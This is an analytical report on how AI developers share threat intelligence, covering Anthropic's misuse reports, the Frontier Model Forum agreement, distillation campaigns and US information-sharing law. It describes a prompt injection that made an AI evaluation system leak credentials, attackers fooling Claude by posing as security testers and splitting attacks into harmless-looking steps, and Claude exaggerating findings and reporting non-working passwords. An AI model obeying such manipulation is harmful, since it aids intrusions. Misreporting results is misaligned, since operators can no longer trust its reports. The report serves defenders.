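This is the case in which a hosting provider could most clearly have acted. With the addresses of the ten servers and the times they were active, Amazon could have found the customer, suspended the machines and preserved the evidence. It would have had more trouble spotting the servers without a tip, because security researchers also download apps in bulk and search them for exposed keys. Anthropic says it contacted authorities, industry partners and victims, but it does not name Amazon. Amazon sells access to Claude through its Bedrock service, so the two companies presumably have ways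 to reach each other quickly.

The domain was a good indicator because a registrar or website host needed no knowledge of AI to see that it imitated a police force. Telegram could have acted on the group where the stolen keys arrived, and Anthropic lists Telegram group IDs among its indicators. The owner of the AI key had three weeks to notice that someone else was using it.

Even a day could be too long for the companies under attack. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes two examples from this group. In one, attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for Microsoft's cloud, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. In the other, attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A warning sent to an abuse desk the next morning would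 have been too late to prevent that takeover, though it might still have exposed the attackers' servers before the next attack.

### Thirty AI companies in four days

GTG-50020 was a Russian-speaking criminal actor that attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies before turning to the AI industry. In one of those earlier attacks, the actor took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

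The first AI target was a vendor with an automated system for evaluating AI. The actor put malicious instructions in material the system processed, and the system revealed its credentials, including the vendor's keys for several AI companies' models. The actor's own attacks then switched automatically to using these keys. The actor next attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days from the same servers and addresses, using much the same method on each. The goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says every attempt to do so failed.

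The shared addresses were the most useful indicator. If the first vendor had noticed the theft and passed on the addresses within hours, the other companies could have searched their logs and blocked the connections, and the host could have suspended the machines. A feed would have been much more likely to arrive in time than an email to an abuse desk, but only if the first vendor had noticed the theft. Anthropic's public list of addresses may still help companies discover old break-ins.

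The vendor also had to replace its keys at every AI company it used. Each developer could see misuse only of the key it had issued, so a developer that noticed the theft would have had good reason to ask the vendor which other keys were stored in the same place. The vendor could then have warned the other developers or cancelled the keys itself.

### A reseller that sold something else

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but connected customers to a different company's model. Meanwhile, the group's software searched customers' computers for login details and stole their Anthropic accounts, which the group sold to other resellers.

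Anthropic would have difficulty detecting this fraud from its own logs because the customers' prompts went to another model. It would see only the later use of the stolen accounts, under their owners' names. The company that ran the substitute model might have noticed an account carrying conversations from many unrelated people, but a legitimate business with a chatbot can look similar.

The reseller's site distributed password-stealing software, so a host or registrar could have acted on its domain without judging anyone's politics. Security firms could have added the software's file hash to their products. Anthropic published indicators for this group as well.

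The account owners could have acted on an unexpected login or charge, but replacing the key was not enough on its own. In a similar scheme that Anthropic describes, malware stayed on the victim's computer and sent the thieves each new login as the victim created it. A developer that warns a customer about a stolen key should also tell them to check the computer it was stolen from and create the new key on a clean one.

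## Anthropic's espionage reports and the dispute over missing indicators

Anthropic published indicators for each of these stolen-key cases, but ten months earlier it had published none when it described a spying campaign that it attributed to the Chinese state. Security researchers complained that they had nothing to look for in their networks. Anthropic replied that it had shared the details privately.

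### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its tool for having Claude write and run software, to break into companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group, which the company calls GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, though some press coverage counted all 30 as breached.

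The operators had built a program that divided an attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave each job to a Claude agent. The agents ran ordinary security-testing tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Each job looked harmless on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

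Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. People also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic bases its estimate on the pattern of the requests and their pace, which reached several per second, but does not explain how it arrived at a percentage.

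The estimate seems to cover only the attacks. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the program, which was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

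Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them. It notified authorities and "industry partners", and shared information with affected organisations where it thought appropriate. It published its report on November 13, about two months after it first noticed the group. The report contains no server addresses, domains, file hashes or account names, and does not identify the victims or the testing tools. It also does not name any company or hosting provider that received a warning.

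### What the critics wanted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report had no indicators of compromise or anything else defenders could act on, and that the techniques were "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". The Stack, a technology news site, collected similar complaints, including one from a security specialist who writes as djnn. He or she listed what a threat report usually contains, such as domains, file hashes, the addresses and dates of phishing emails, and the attackers' tools. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier, which also covered suspected Chinese hackers who used language models but included indicators.

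Djnn also objected that outsiders could verify very little of the report. This mattered most for the claim that the Chinese state was behind the campaign. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence because many people share them and anyone can imitate them. The overlap in servers is stronger evidence, but other security firms would have needed the servers' addresses to check it against their own records.

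Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a major American model when they could have built something in-house. She suggested that they wanted people to notice.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but also wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures, and to know how often people had to step in. Defenders would have learned more about how the attackers worked from these details than from a list of addresses. But other attackers could have copied the prompts that had fooled Claude.

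Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Publishing indicators would probably not have settled this accusation, because it was about Anthropic's motives.

### The case for sharing privately

Klein answered that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and other organisations with which it had information-sharing agreements. He said the company had not wanted to publish the indicators. He did not name the recipients or mention a hosting provider, though the technology firms may have included a cloud company.

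There are good reasons to keep such a list private, at least for a while. Attackers who read it learn which of their servers defenders have found, and can guess that the others are still safe to use. While the list is private, a security firm or host can watch a known server to see which other machines connect to it, which may reveal more victims.

But secrecy was probably much less useful by November than in September. The group already knew from the bans that Anthropic had detected it, and a careful group would have changed servers within two months. Publishing the old addresses would still have let organisations search their past network logs for them. Investigators might have had a reason to wait longer if they were still watching servers in use, but Klein did not say so. If Saade was right that the group wanted attention, secrecy was even less useful.

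Anthropic could directly warn the organisations it saw in the group's sessions. The lack of indicators disadvantaged those it could not see or had no agreement with. The group may have used the same servers to attack other organisations by hand or with another company's model, and a small hosting provider may have been renting the group a server without knowing it.

File hashes would have helped less than addresses because the group relied mostly on publicly available testing tools, and the hash of such a tool also matches the copies that legitimate testers use. Beaumont's point about existing detections also means that defenders already had some protection against these tools. They lacked a list of the group's servers and the dates when it used them. Anthropic could probably have got most of the benefit of both approaches by sharing that list privately in September and publishing it in November.

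### A study of 832 banned accounts

In June 2026 Anthropic published a study of attackers' methods that drew on many more cases. The study used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. In ATT&CK, a tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as phishing. Each technique has an ID, so companies that have seen the same behaviour can describe it the same way.

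In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to identify the techniques used. They summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques in the summary, and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

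Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks or avoid detection. Far fewer used it to move around inside a network they had already entered.

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 55% |
| Moving from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% |

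The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Adding these factors let the team give a substantial score to someone who had built working malware but had no known victims. Risk formulas often multiply such factors instead, which makes the whole score zero if any one of them is zero.

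The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They think attackers' behaviour also changed, because account discovery (finding valid accounts inside a network) became more common and phishing less so.

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. It differed from them in using a program that let Claude carry out one step after another and choose what to do next. ATT&CK had no ID for this, so a security team that received only a list of the group's techniques would have missed the most important thing about it. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add such behaviour to the catalogue.

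Anthropic gave some of the results to Verizon for the 2026 edition of its annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. This is a good way to tell many security teams which methods are becoming more common, but it doesn't help them find a particular attacker because Anthropic anonymised the data. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic also continues to share indicators with government and industry partners, but do not name them.

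A sample of banned accounts cannot show how common this misuse is. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a short summary of the study, describes the 832 accounts as a subset of those banned for such activity but does not give the total. The sample also leaves out attackers Anthropic never caught. A rise in the share of risky accounts does not show that the number of attackers grew. Anthropic itself decided where medium risk begins.

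Choosing accounts with plenty of detail may also have skewed the results. Four in five had used Claude Code, perhaps partly because a long coding session reveals more about an attack than a few questions in a chat.

The low figure for moving around inside networks is also hard to interpret because some attackers may have done this by hand or with another model, and Anthropic may have banned others before they got that far. The study cannot show how many of the attacks would have succeeded without Claude.

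### The indicators in the September 2026 report

Anthropic had changed its practice by September 10, 2026. The report it published that day, which also covers the stolen-key cases, includes indicators for many of its cases, and their types vary considerably. The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) gives the report's length as 154 pages.

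| Case | What Anthropic lists |
|---|---|
| Network of fraudulent dating apps | Domains, an IP address, a Google Cloud address, names of app packages |
| Election manipulation platform in Malaysia | Domains, IP addresses of hosting servers, code repositories, fake accounts |
| About 70 fake news sites run from France | A sample of the domains and the matching X accounts |
| Iranian malware for spying on people in Iran | Traces on infected machines, Telegram control channels, network behaviour |
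| Chinese monitoring of religious groups | Types of target, report templates, typical vocabulary |

The Malaysian list would be most useful to a hosting provider, since it includes the addresses of servers that the operators used. The list for the Chinese monitoring operation would be almost useless to a host, but it might help another AI developer recognise the same work on its own platform.

In the dating app case, a Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Anthropic published the address of a proxy server in the United States that carried the operation's traffic. It also published the address's network number, which makes it easier to find the right company to contact. But it dated the address only to April, which may be too vague for a host to identify the customer.

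Anthropic also sent Apple and Google the identities under which the studio published its apps, and details of how the apps got through app store review. The operation's backend ran on Google Cloud, so Google could also suspend it, although Anthropic mentions sending Google only the app store information. Anthropic shared other findings with the AI companies whose models the studio had used alongside Claude.

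The report is available as a web page and a PDF. It puts the usual brackets around the dots in domains, so a security team has to convert them before loading them into its own tools. A person also has to read the explanations. In a case about a company that profiled social media users in Iran and the Gulf, Anthropic lists hashtags that the company tracked and warns that they do not identify the company. A program that copied the hashtags as indicators would flag ordinary people discussing politics.

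Anthropic still holds some details back. It published only a sample of the fake news domains and says the full list is available separately. It gave no list for GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. The group had AI agents search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, and one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

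For GTG-10007, the product makers would be the most useful people to warn, because they could fix the flaws before anyone exploited them. Anthropic sensibly does not name the products, since doing so would show other attackers where to look. It says only that it shared intelligence about its cyber cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

Security experts mostly welcomed the report. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, noted that security teams could use the report's indicators, and contrasted it with OpenAI's reports. Martin also noted that Anthropic gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects. It is unclear whether the 2025 criticism led to the change.

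David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, worried that companies would stop publishing such reports. He expected some press coverage to blame Claude without mentioning that the public knew about the cases only because Anthropic had investigated them. He thought companies needed incentives, or a legal requirement, to keep disclosing what they find.

### Malware that changes after each detection

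The longest espionage case in the report concerns GTG-20006. Anthropic considers its activity consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator spoke Russian and used the name "JackPoterz". GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the system's design.

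The group's tools included malware for Windows, Android and iPhones, a program for stealing passwords saved in browsers, and a phishing platform. AI agents tested the malware against security products. If any product detected it, the agents changed the code, rebuilt the program and tested it again until none did. They then put the new version on disposable rented servers, where victims' devices could download it.

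Suppose a security firm finds one of these programs on Monday and shares its hash. The agents then rebuild the program, so the hash doesn't match the version used in Tuesday's attack. A company can't use the hash to block that attack, but can still use it to find machines that the group infected earlier.

Hashes have always been easy to change, but evading security products' checks for suspicious patterns in a program's code and behaviour used to take a skilled programmer's time. That is why tools rank near the top of the Pyramid of Pain. GTG-20006 used agents for much of this work, so a detection rule for one of its tools may not stay useful much longer than a hash.

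The group also tried to stop new detection rules from reaching its victims. Some of its Windows malware could freeze a machine's security updates, so the machine would not receive any rule a security company released to detect the malware.

Anthropic concludes that such a group could, "at least in theory", change its malware faster than defenders can write new rules. It does not say how long a rebuild took or how often one succeeded, so it is hard to tell how close GTG-20006 came to that speed. The group also needed a model to do the rebuilding, so banning its accounts would have interrupted the work until it found new accounts or another model. Existing hashes and rules would then have stayed useful for longer.

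In such a case, an AI developer may see which security product detected the malware and what the agents changed to get past it. Sharing this may be more useful than sharing a hash, because the product's maker could use it to write a rule that is harder to avoid. The developer may not have the hash, since it may have seen only the source code and not the finished program. Anthropic does not say whether it gave security companies this kind of help.

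### What stays useful for longer

Domains and server addresses may not have lasted long either. GTG-20006's agents chose and registered domains and set up the servers that sent phishing emails, and people stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. A list of old domains and addresses would still help an organisation check whether anyone there had opened a phishing link.

A host or registrar can learn more from an old address or domain than other recipients, because it can look up the customer behind it. The same payment details or sign-up pattern may lead to servers and domains that the group has not used yet. Criminals and spies can use a new identity for each purchase, but that takes more effort than renting another server. Anthropic does not say that it contacted any company that hosted the group's servers.

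The group's methods would have been harder to replace. Its main way into email accounts was device code phishing, which abuses a genuine sign-in system for devices such as televisions. The attacker starts to sign in and receives a short code, then persuades the victim to enter it on the real login page, which gives the attacker access to the victim's account. An organisation can turn off this type of sign-in for staff who do not need it, which protects them from this kind of phishing whatever domain or malware the attacker uses.

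The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi and changed their DNS records, which tell a device where to find a website. This sent guests' traffic to the group's servers, which showed fake instructions meant to trick them into installing malware. The Wi-Fi companies could look for unexpected changes to their DNS records without knowing anything about the malware. Microsoft had described the method in a July 2026 report, two months before Anthropic's, so the companies had some warning.

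Looking for these methods will raise some false alarms. A hotel network may change its DNS records for an ordinary reason, and a computer may miss security updates because its owner turned it off. Even an old hash is therefore worth checking first, because a match quickly shows which machines need attention.

Blocking the malware and the servers may not end the attackers' access. GTG-20006 registered its own devices in victims' Microsoft accounts and used scheduled programs to renew its stolen login tokens. An organisation that finds one of the group's addresses in its logs should also remove unfamiliar devices and cancel existing logins. Otherwise the group may be able to keep reading the organisation's email from a new server.

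## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement among AI developers

The studio behind the fake dating apps used several companies' AI models, so Anthropic shared some of its findings with the other companies. Since March 2025, six of the largest American developers have had a standing agreement to exchange certain kinds of warning. They are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum deals with "frontier" models, meaning the most capable at any given time. It is small, with revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Its board consists of one employee from each member.

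### What members can share

Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. The three categories below come from the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. An example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they work, and indicators.
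- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. The Forum also lists "model autonomy" here.

The second category is narrower than its name suggests, because it covers threats to AI models and not crimes that people commit with them. The scammers in Poipet used ChatGPT to defraud people on WhatsApp but did not attack ChatGPT itself, so their account names do not clearly fit any category. A stolen API key fits much better, since the thief has no right to use the model. So does the attack on some thirty AI companies by a criminal who wanted an unreleased version of Claude. The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 is harder to place. The trick of telling Claude that it was testing defences is a vulnerability, but the addresses of the group's servers may fall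 outside the agreement.

Members can still share such details in other ways, as OpenAI and Meta did with details about scammers. Before it announced the agreement, the Forum also briefed researchers at member companies on lessons from OpenAI's threat reports.

"Model autonomy" is a model's ability to act without human direction. For example, a member could tell the others that a model can rent its own servers. It is less clear whether the category covers the address of a server that a particular agent has rented.

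The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. For example, if OpenAI sends Google a collection of jailbreaks, Google can test Gemini against them and train it to resist them, but can't use them to make Gemini a better product in general. The Forum does not explain how it would find out if a member ignored these limits.

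### The antitrust problem

The members are competitors, and American antitrust law restricts what competitors can tell one another. The Forum spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers on the scope of the agreement and its legal protections. The narrow categories and permitted uses probably reduce the antitrust risk, because they make it harder for members to use the agreement as cover for exchanging business plans.

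In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law. But according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from FDD, a Washington national security research institute, their statement made an exception for information that could reveal important business details or affect prices. An IP address reveals very little about prices, but a record of how many requests a customer made and what it paid for them reveals much more.

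The agencies had also published broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. One FTC commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, warned that this would leave businesses "grasping in the dark". The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants the agencies to say explicitly that sharing cybersecurity intelligence is safe. The Justice Department has argued in court that exchanging information can be illegal even if nobody agreed to fix prices, and even if companies share only aggregated data, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). State attorneys general are also watching information sharing, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

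It is hard to tell how much sharing this uncertainty prevents, since nobody sees the messages that companies withhold on legal advice. ICLE cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models they had already released. Antitrust worries may have been one reason for this limit, but either company might have wanted to keep an unreleased model away from its main rival regardless of antitrust law.

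Members would probably face greater legal risk if they agreed to refuse the same customers, because this could look like a boycott. A developer can reduce that risk by sending the evidence and letting each recipient decide what to do.

In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's executive director asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law. Meserole said guidance on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) would be especially valuable.

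### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum complains that people often confuse three activities that need different arrangements.

| Activity | When it happens | Who takes part | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously, often before anything goes wrong | Developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | Learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After a defined event, usually by a deadline | A company informs an authority | Oversight |
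| Incident response | As soon as someone identifies the incident | The developer's own teams, affected parties and outside helpers | Containing the damage and recovering |

Suppose a member discovers that someone has used a stolen key to access an unreleased model. Cancelling the key and checking what the thief saw are part of responding to the incident. Telling the other five members how the thief got in is information sharing. Notifying a government agency when the law requires it is incident reporting, and the agency may want different information from what a competitor needs.

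The Forum worries that companies will share less if joining a sharing group can trigger a duty to report. It therefore wants laws to define reportable incidents narrowly and allow enough time for analysis. The concern is reasonable, since a company might hesitate to mention a near miss to its competitors if that also meant notifying a regulator. But the Forum's members would themselves have to report, so they also have an interest in narrow duties.

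A warning to a hosting provider does not fit neatly into any of these activities, because it is usually voluntary, like sharing, but may be as urgent as a response, since the attacker can move the server. The Forum says that outside lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies may help with a response. It does not mention the attacker's hosting provider, and it sets no target for how quickly a warning should arrive.

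### What the first year achieved

In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. By May, it was saying that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

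Outsiders can verify almost none of this. The Forum has not said how many warnings members sent, which members sent them, or what any recipient changed as a result. It has good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but it could publish the number of warnings without helping an attacker. The Global Signal Exchange, which pools reports of scams, publishes its number of signals and names some of its data providers.

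The Forum promised in May to publish more lessons "over the coming months". Its *Publications* page, whose latest entry is from July 31, 2026, lists nothing further about the agreement. The sharing may well be useful, since a developer can test a jailbreak on its own model within minutes of receiving it, but the only evidence that it has improved anything comes from the Forum, which runs it.

### Who is outside the agreement

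To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of working on safety, and intends to contribute. This excludes most security firms and any hosting provider that only rents out servers. Some developers have not joined either, including Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese companies whose models many people run.

However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run three of the world's largest clouds, and Amazon's representative on the Forum's board works for Amazon Web Services, its hosting business. In principle, an indicator that Anthropic shares through the Forum could reach the company that rents an attacker a server. In the case of the criminal with ten servers at Amazon, the theft of an AI key would arguably have made the servers' addresses a "threat" under the agreement.

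It is unclear whether Amazon could then have used the addresses to suspend the servers. The permitted uses include improving threat detection and monitoring, but the Forum does not mention action against hosting customers. The AI staff who receive a warning may also rarely work with the abuse desk. A member that wants a cloud company to act on a server should probably contact that company's abuse desk as well as using the Forum.

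The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and is exploring how to share with governments. It does not mention hosting providers in these plans, although it aims more generally to build channels to "relevant stakeholders".

### Copying a model through its answers

The best-documented cooperation between these developers concerns distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) deals with people who do it covertly, usually in breach of the developer's terms.

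The teacher model's reasoning is especially valuable because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Developers usually hide the full reasoning, so distillers try to draw it out. They may ask the model to solve a difficult problem step by step, correct a draft of someone else's reasoning, or grade an answer and explain the grade. A student or researcher might ask for the same things, so the developer can learn very little from a single request.

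Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities. Together they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell it.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Some of the signs that linked the accounts |
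|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request details that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request details that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request details, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt any business might send, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. It then used IP addresses and other details to identify who was responsible.

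In some cases, "industry partners" helped with the attribution because they had seen the same actors behaving in the same way on their own platforms. This makes a coincidence less likely, although Anthropic does not name the partners or say which of the three campaigns they saw. It also did not publish any addresses or account details, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

The proxy services give developers a good reason to share signs of misuse. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. It spread its traffic across Anthropic's API and the clouds that sell Claude, and replaced accounts as they were banned. A payment method that appears on forty Claude accounts may also appear on accounts at OpenAI or Google, and those companies could find the accounts by searching their own records for it.

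Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. That list is more specific than the "industry partners" mentioned in most threat reports. The cloud providers were presumably useful mainly because they sell access to Claude. Anthropic did not say whether it also asked any of them to suspend servers that the proxy services rented.

Developers also need to share information quickly. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model. A monthly meeting between developers would have been much too slow to respond to that change.

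### Cooperation since April 2026

On April 6, 2026, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026). Distillation through fraudulent accounts fits the agreement fairly well because it involves unauthorised access to a model, but the companies were unsure how much they could legally share, according to ICLE's summary of Bloomberg's report.

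The cooperation did not stop the copying. In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone, nearly seven times the figure it gave in February. Some of the increase may be due to better detection or a longer counting period. At the end of that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

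There are signs that distillation became harder, though. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a November Reuters report in which a person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, missed its November target for releasing a new model, and one source partly blamed tougher safeguards. The sources do not say how much of this was due to sharing and how much to each developer's own defences.

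Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta. Both belong to the Forum, and Google was one of the three companies in the April report. If OpenAI and Anthropic had given them good indicators, these apparently were not enough to keep Moonshot out. Moonshot may have used new accounts that did not match earlier indicators. Google's and Meta's models had also become more attractive, since the source said their latest releases were now good substitutes.

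Distillers can also avoid using fraudulent accounts by buying conversations that other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct attacks. The developer sees only ordinary customers making normal requests, and has no suspicious address to share.

A distiller who can't get an account from Anthropic may still be able to reach Claude through a smaller model provider, cloud platform or API aggregator (a company that offers many developers' models through one service). Many of these companies lack the expertise to defend themselves. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* calls the current sharing of indicators ad hoc and recommends a government-led framework that would also help these smaller companies.

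### Is this about money?

The developers have a commercial reason to cooperate against distillation. FDD notes that many of the leading Chinese models allegedly trained on American ones are cheaper or free to use. Unlike a romance scam written with ChatGPT, which takes money from its victim, a good copy of ChatGPT could take customers from OpenAI. Anthropic also uses the distillation cases to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back the same competitors.

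The developers also give a safety reason. A student model may learn to write attack code without learning the teacher's refusals, and once its developer publishes the model, anyone can use it. Both this argument and the commercial one are weaker if the student learns very little from distillation. IAPS points out that a teacher's answers do not always improve a student, and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Anthropic says distillers also use Claude to produce the tasks for that kind of training.

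Financial motives do not explain the agreement itself very well. Members signed it almost a year before Anthropic's accusations, and the Forum says members have used it to share jailbreaks, which do not directly cost a developer many sales. Developers have also publicised distillation but say much less about the jailbreaks they exchange, so sharing may only appear to have gone furthest on distillation.

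A simpler explanation is that the companies that receive these warnings can act on them and benefit from doing so. If Anthropic sends OpenAI a list of payment methods, OpenAI can search its own accounts for them and ban the matches the same day, and it may later have something useful to send back. A hosting provider that acts on a tip about a scam server mostly gets extra work and loses a paying customer. It could share the addresses of other servers the same customer rents, but the Forum's agreement gives it no way to do so.

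## Government clearinghouses, legal protection and reporting duties

American antitrust law helped to narrow the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, but the federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of the antitrust risk of sharing "cyber threat indicators." Companies may share these with one another and with the government, and the Act shields them from lawsuits and antitrust claims for doing so. The Act is often called CISA 2015, an acronym it shares with the federal cybersecurity agency.

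According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), information shared under the Act is also exempt from federal and state disclosure requirements. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says the Act also restricts how regulators can use this information, which matters to a developer that wants to report an attack on its own systems without giving a regulator evidence against itself. Sharing is voluntary, and a hosting provider that receives a warning has no duty under the Act to do anything about it.

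### What counts as an indicator

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, or "malicious cyber command and control". A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. The definition of a threat excludes speech that the First Amendment protects and conduct that only breaks a consumer term of service.

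Congress wrote the definition with hacking in mind, but AI developers ban people for many other reasons. The table applies the definition to the kinds of detail that came up in earlier cases, though a court might decide some of them differently.

| Detail a developer might share | Is it a cyber threat indicator? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Address of a server that collects stolen passwords | Yes | The server is part of a break-in |
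| Domain of a page that imitates a company's login | Yes | It tricks users into giving attackers access |
| Addresses of someone using a stolen API key | Probably | The thief has no right to use the account |
| Payment details that link distillation accounts | Unclear | The accounts break the developer's terms but may not harm its systems |
| Phone number of a romance scammer | Probably not | The victim sends money, and nobody attacks a computer |
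| Domain of a propaganda site | Probably not | Publishing articles attacks no system, and the First Amendment may protect it |

A developer can still share the scammer's phone number, but it can't rely on the Act for legal protection if someone sues. OpenAI presumably shares details of this kind with Meta.

Jailbreaks are another unclear case. A prompt that makes a company's chatbot reveal customer records defeats a security control in the ordinary sense, but one that gets a model to write a scam script defeats a safety rule without harming any system or data. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions arguably cover much of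 what is needed for AI. He would still like Congress to add new ones for things like distillation attacks.

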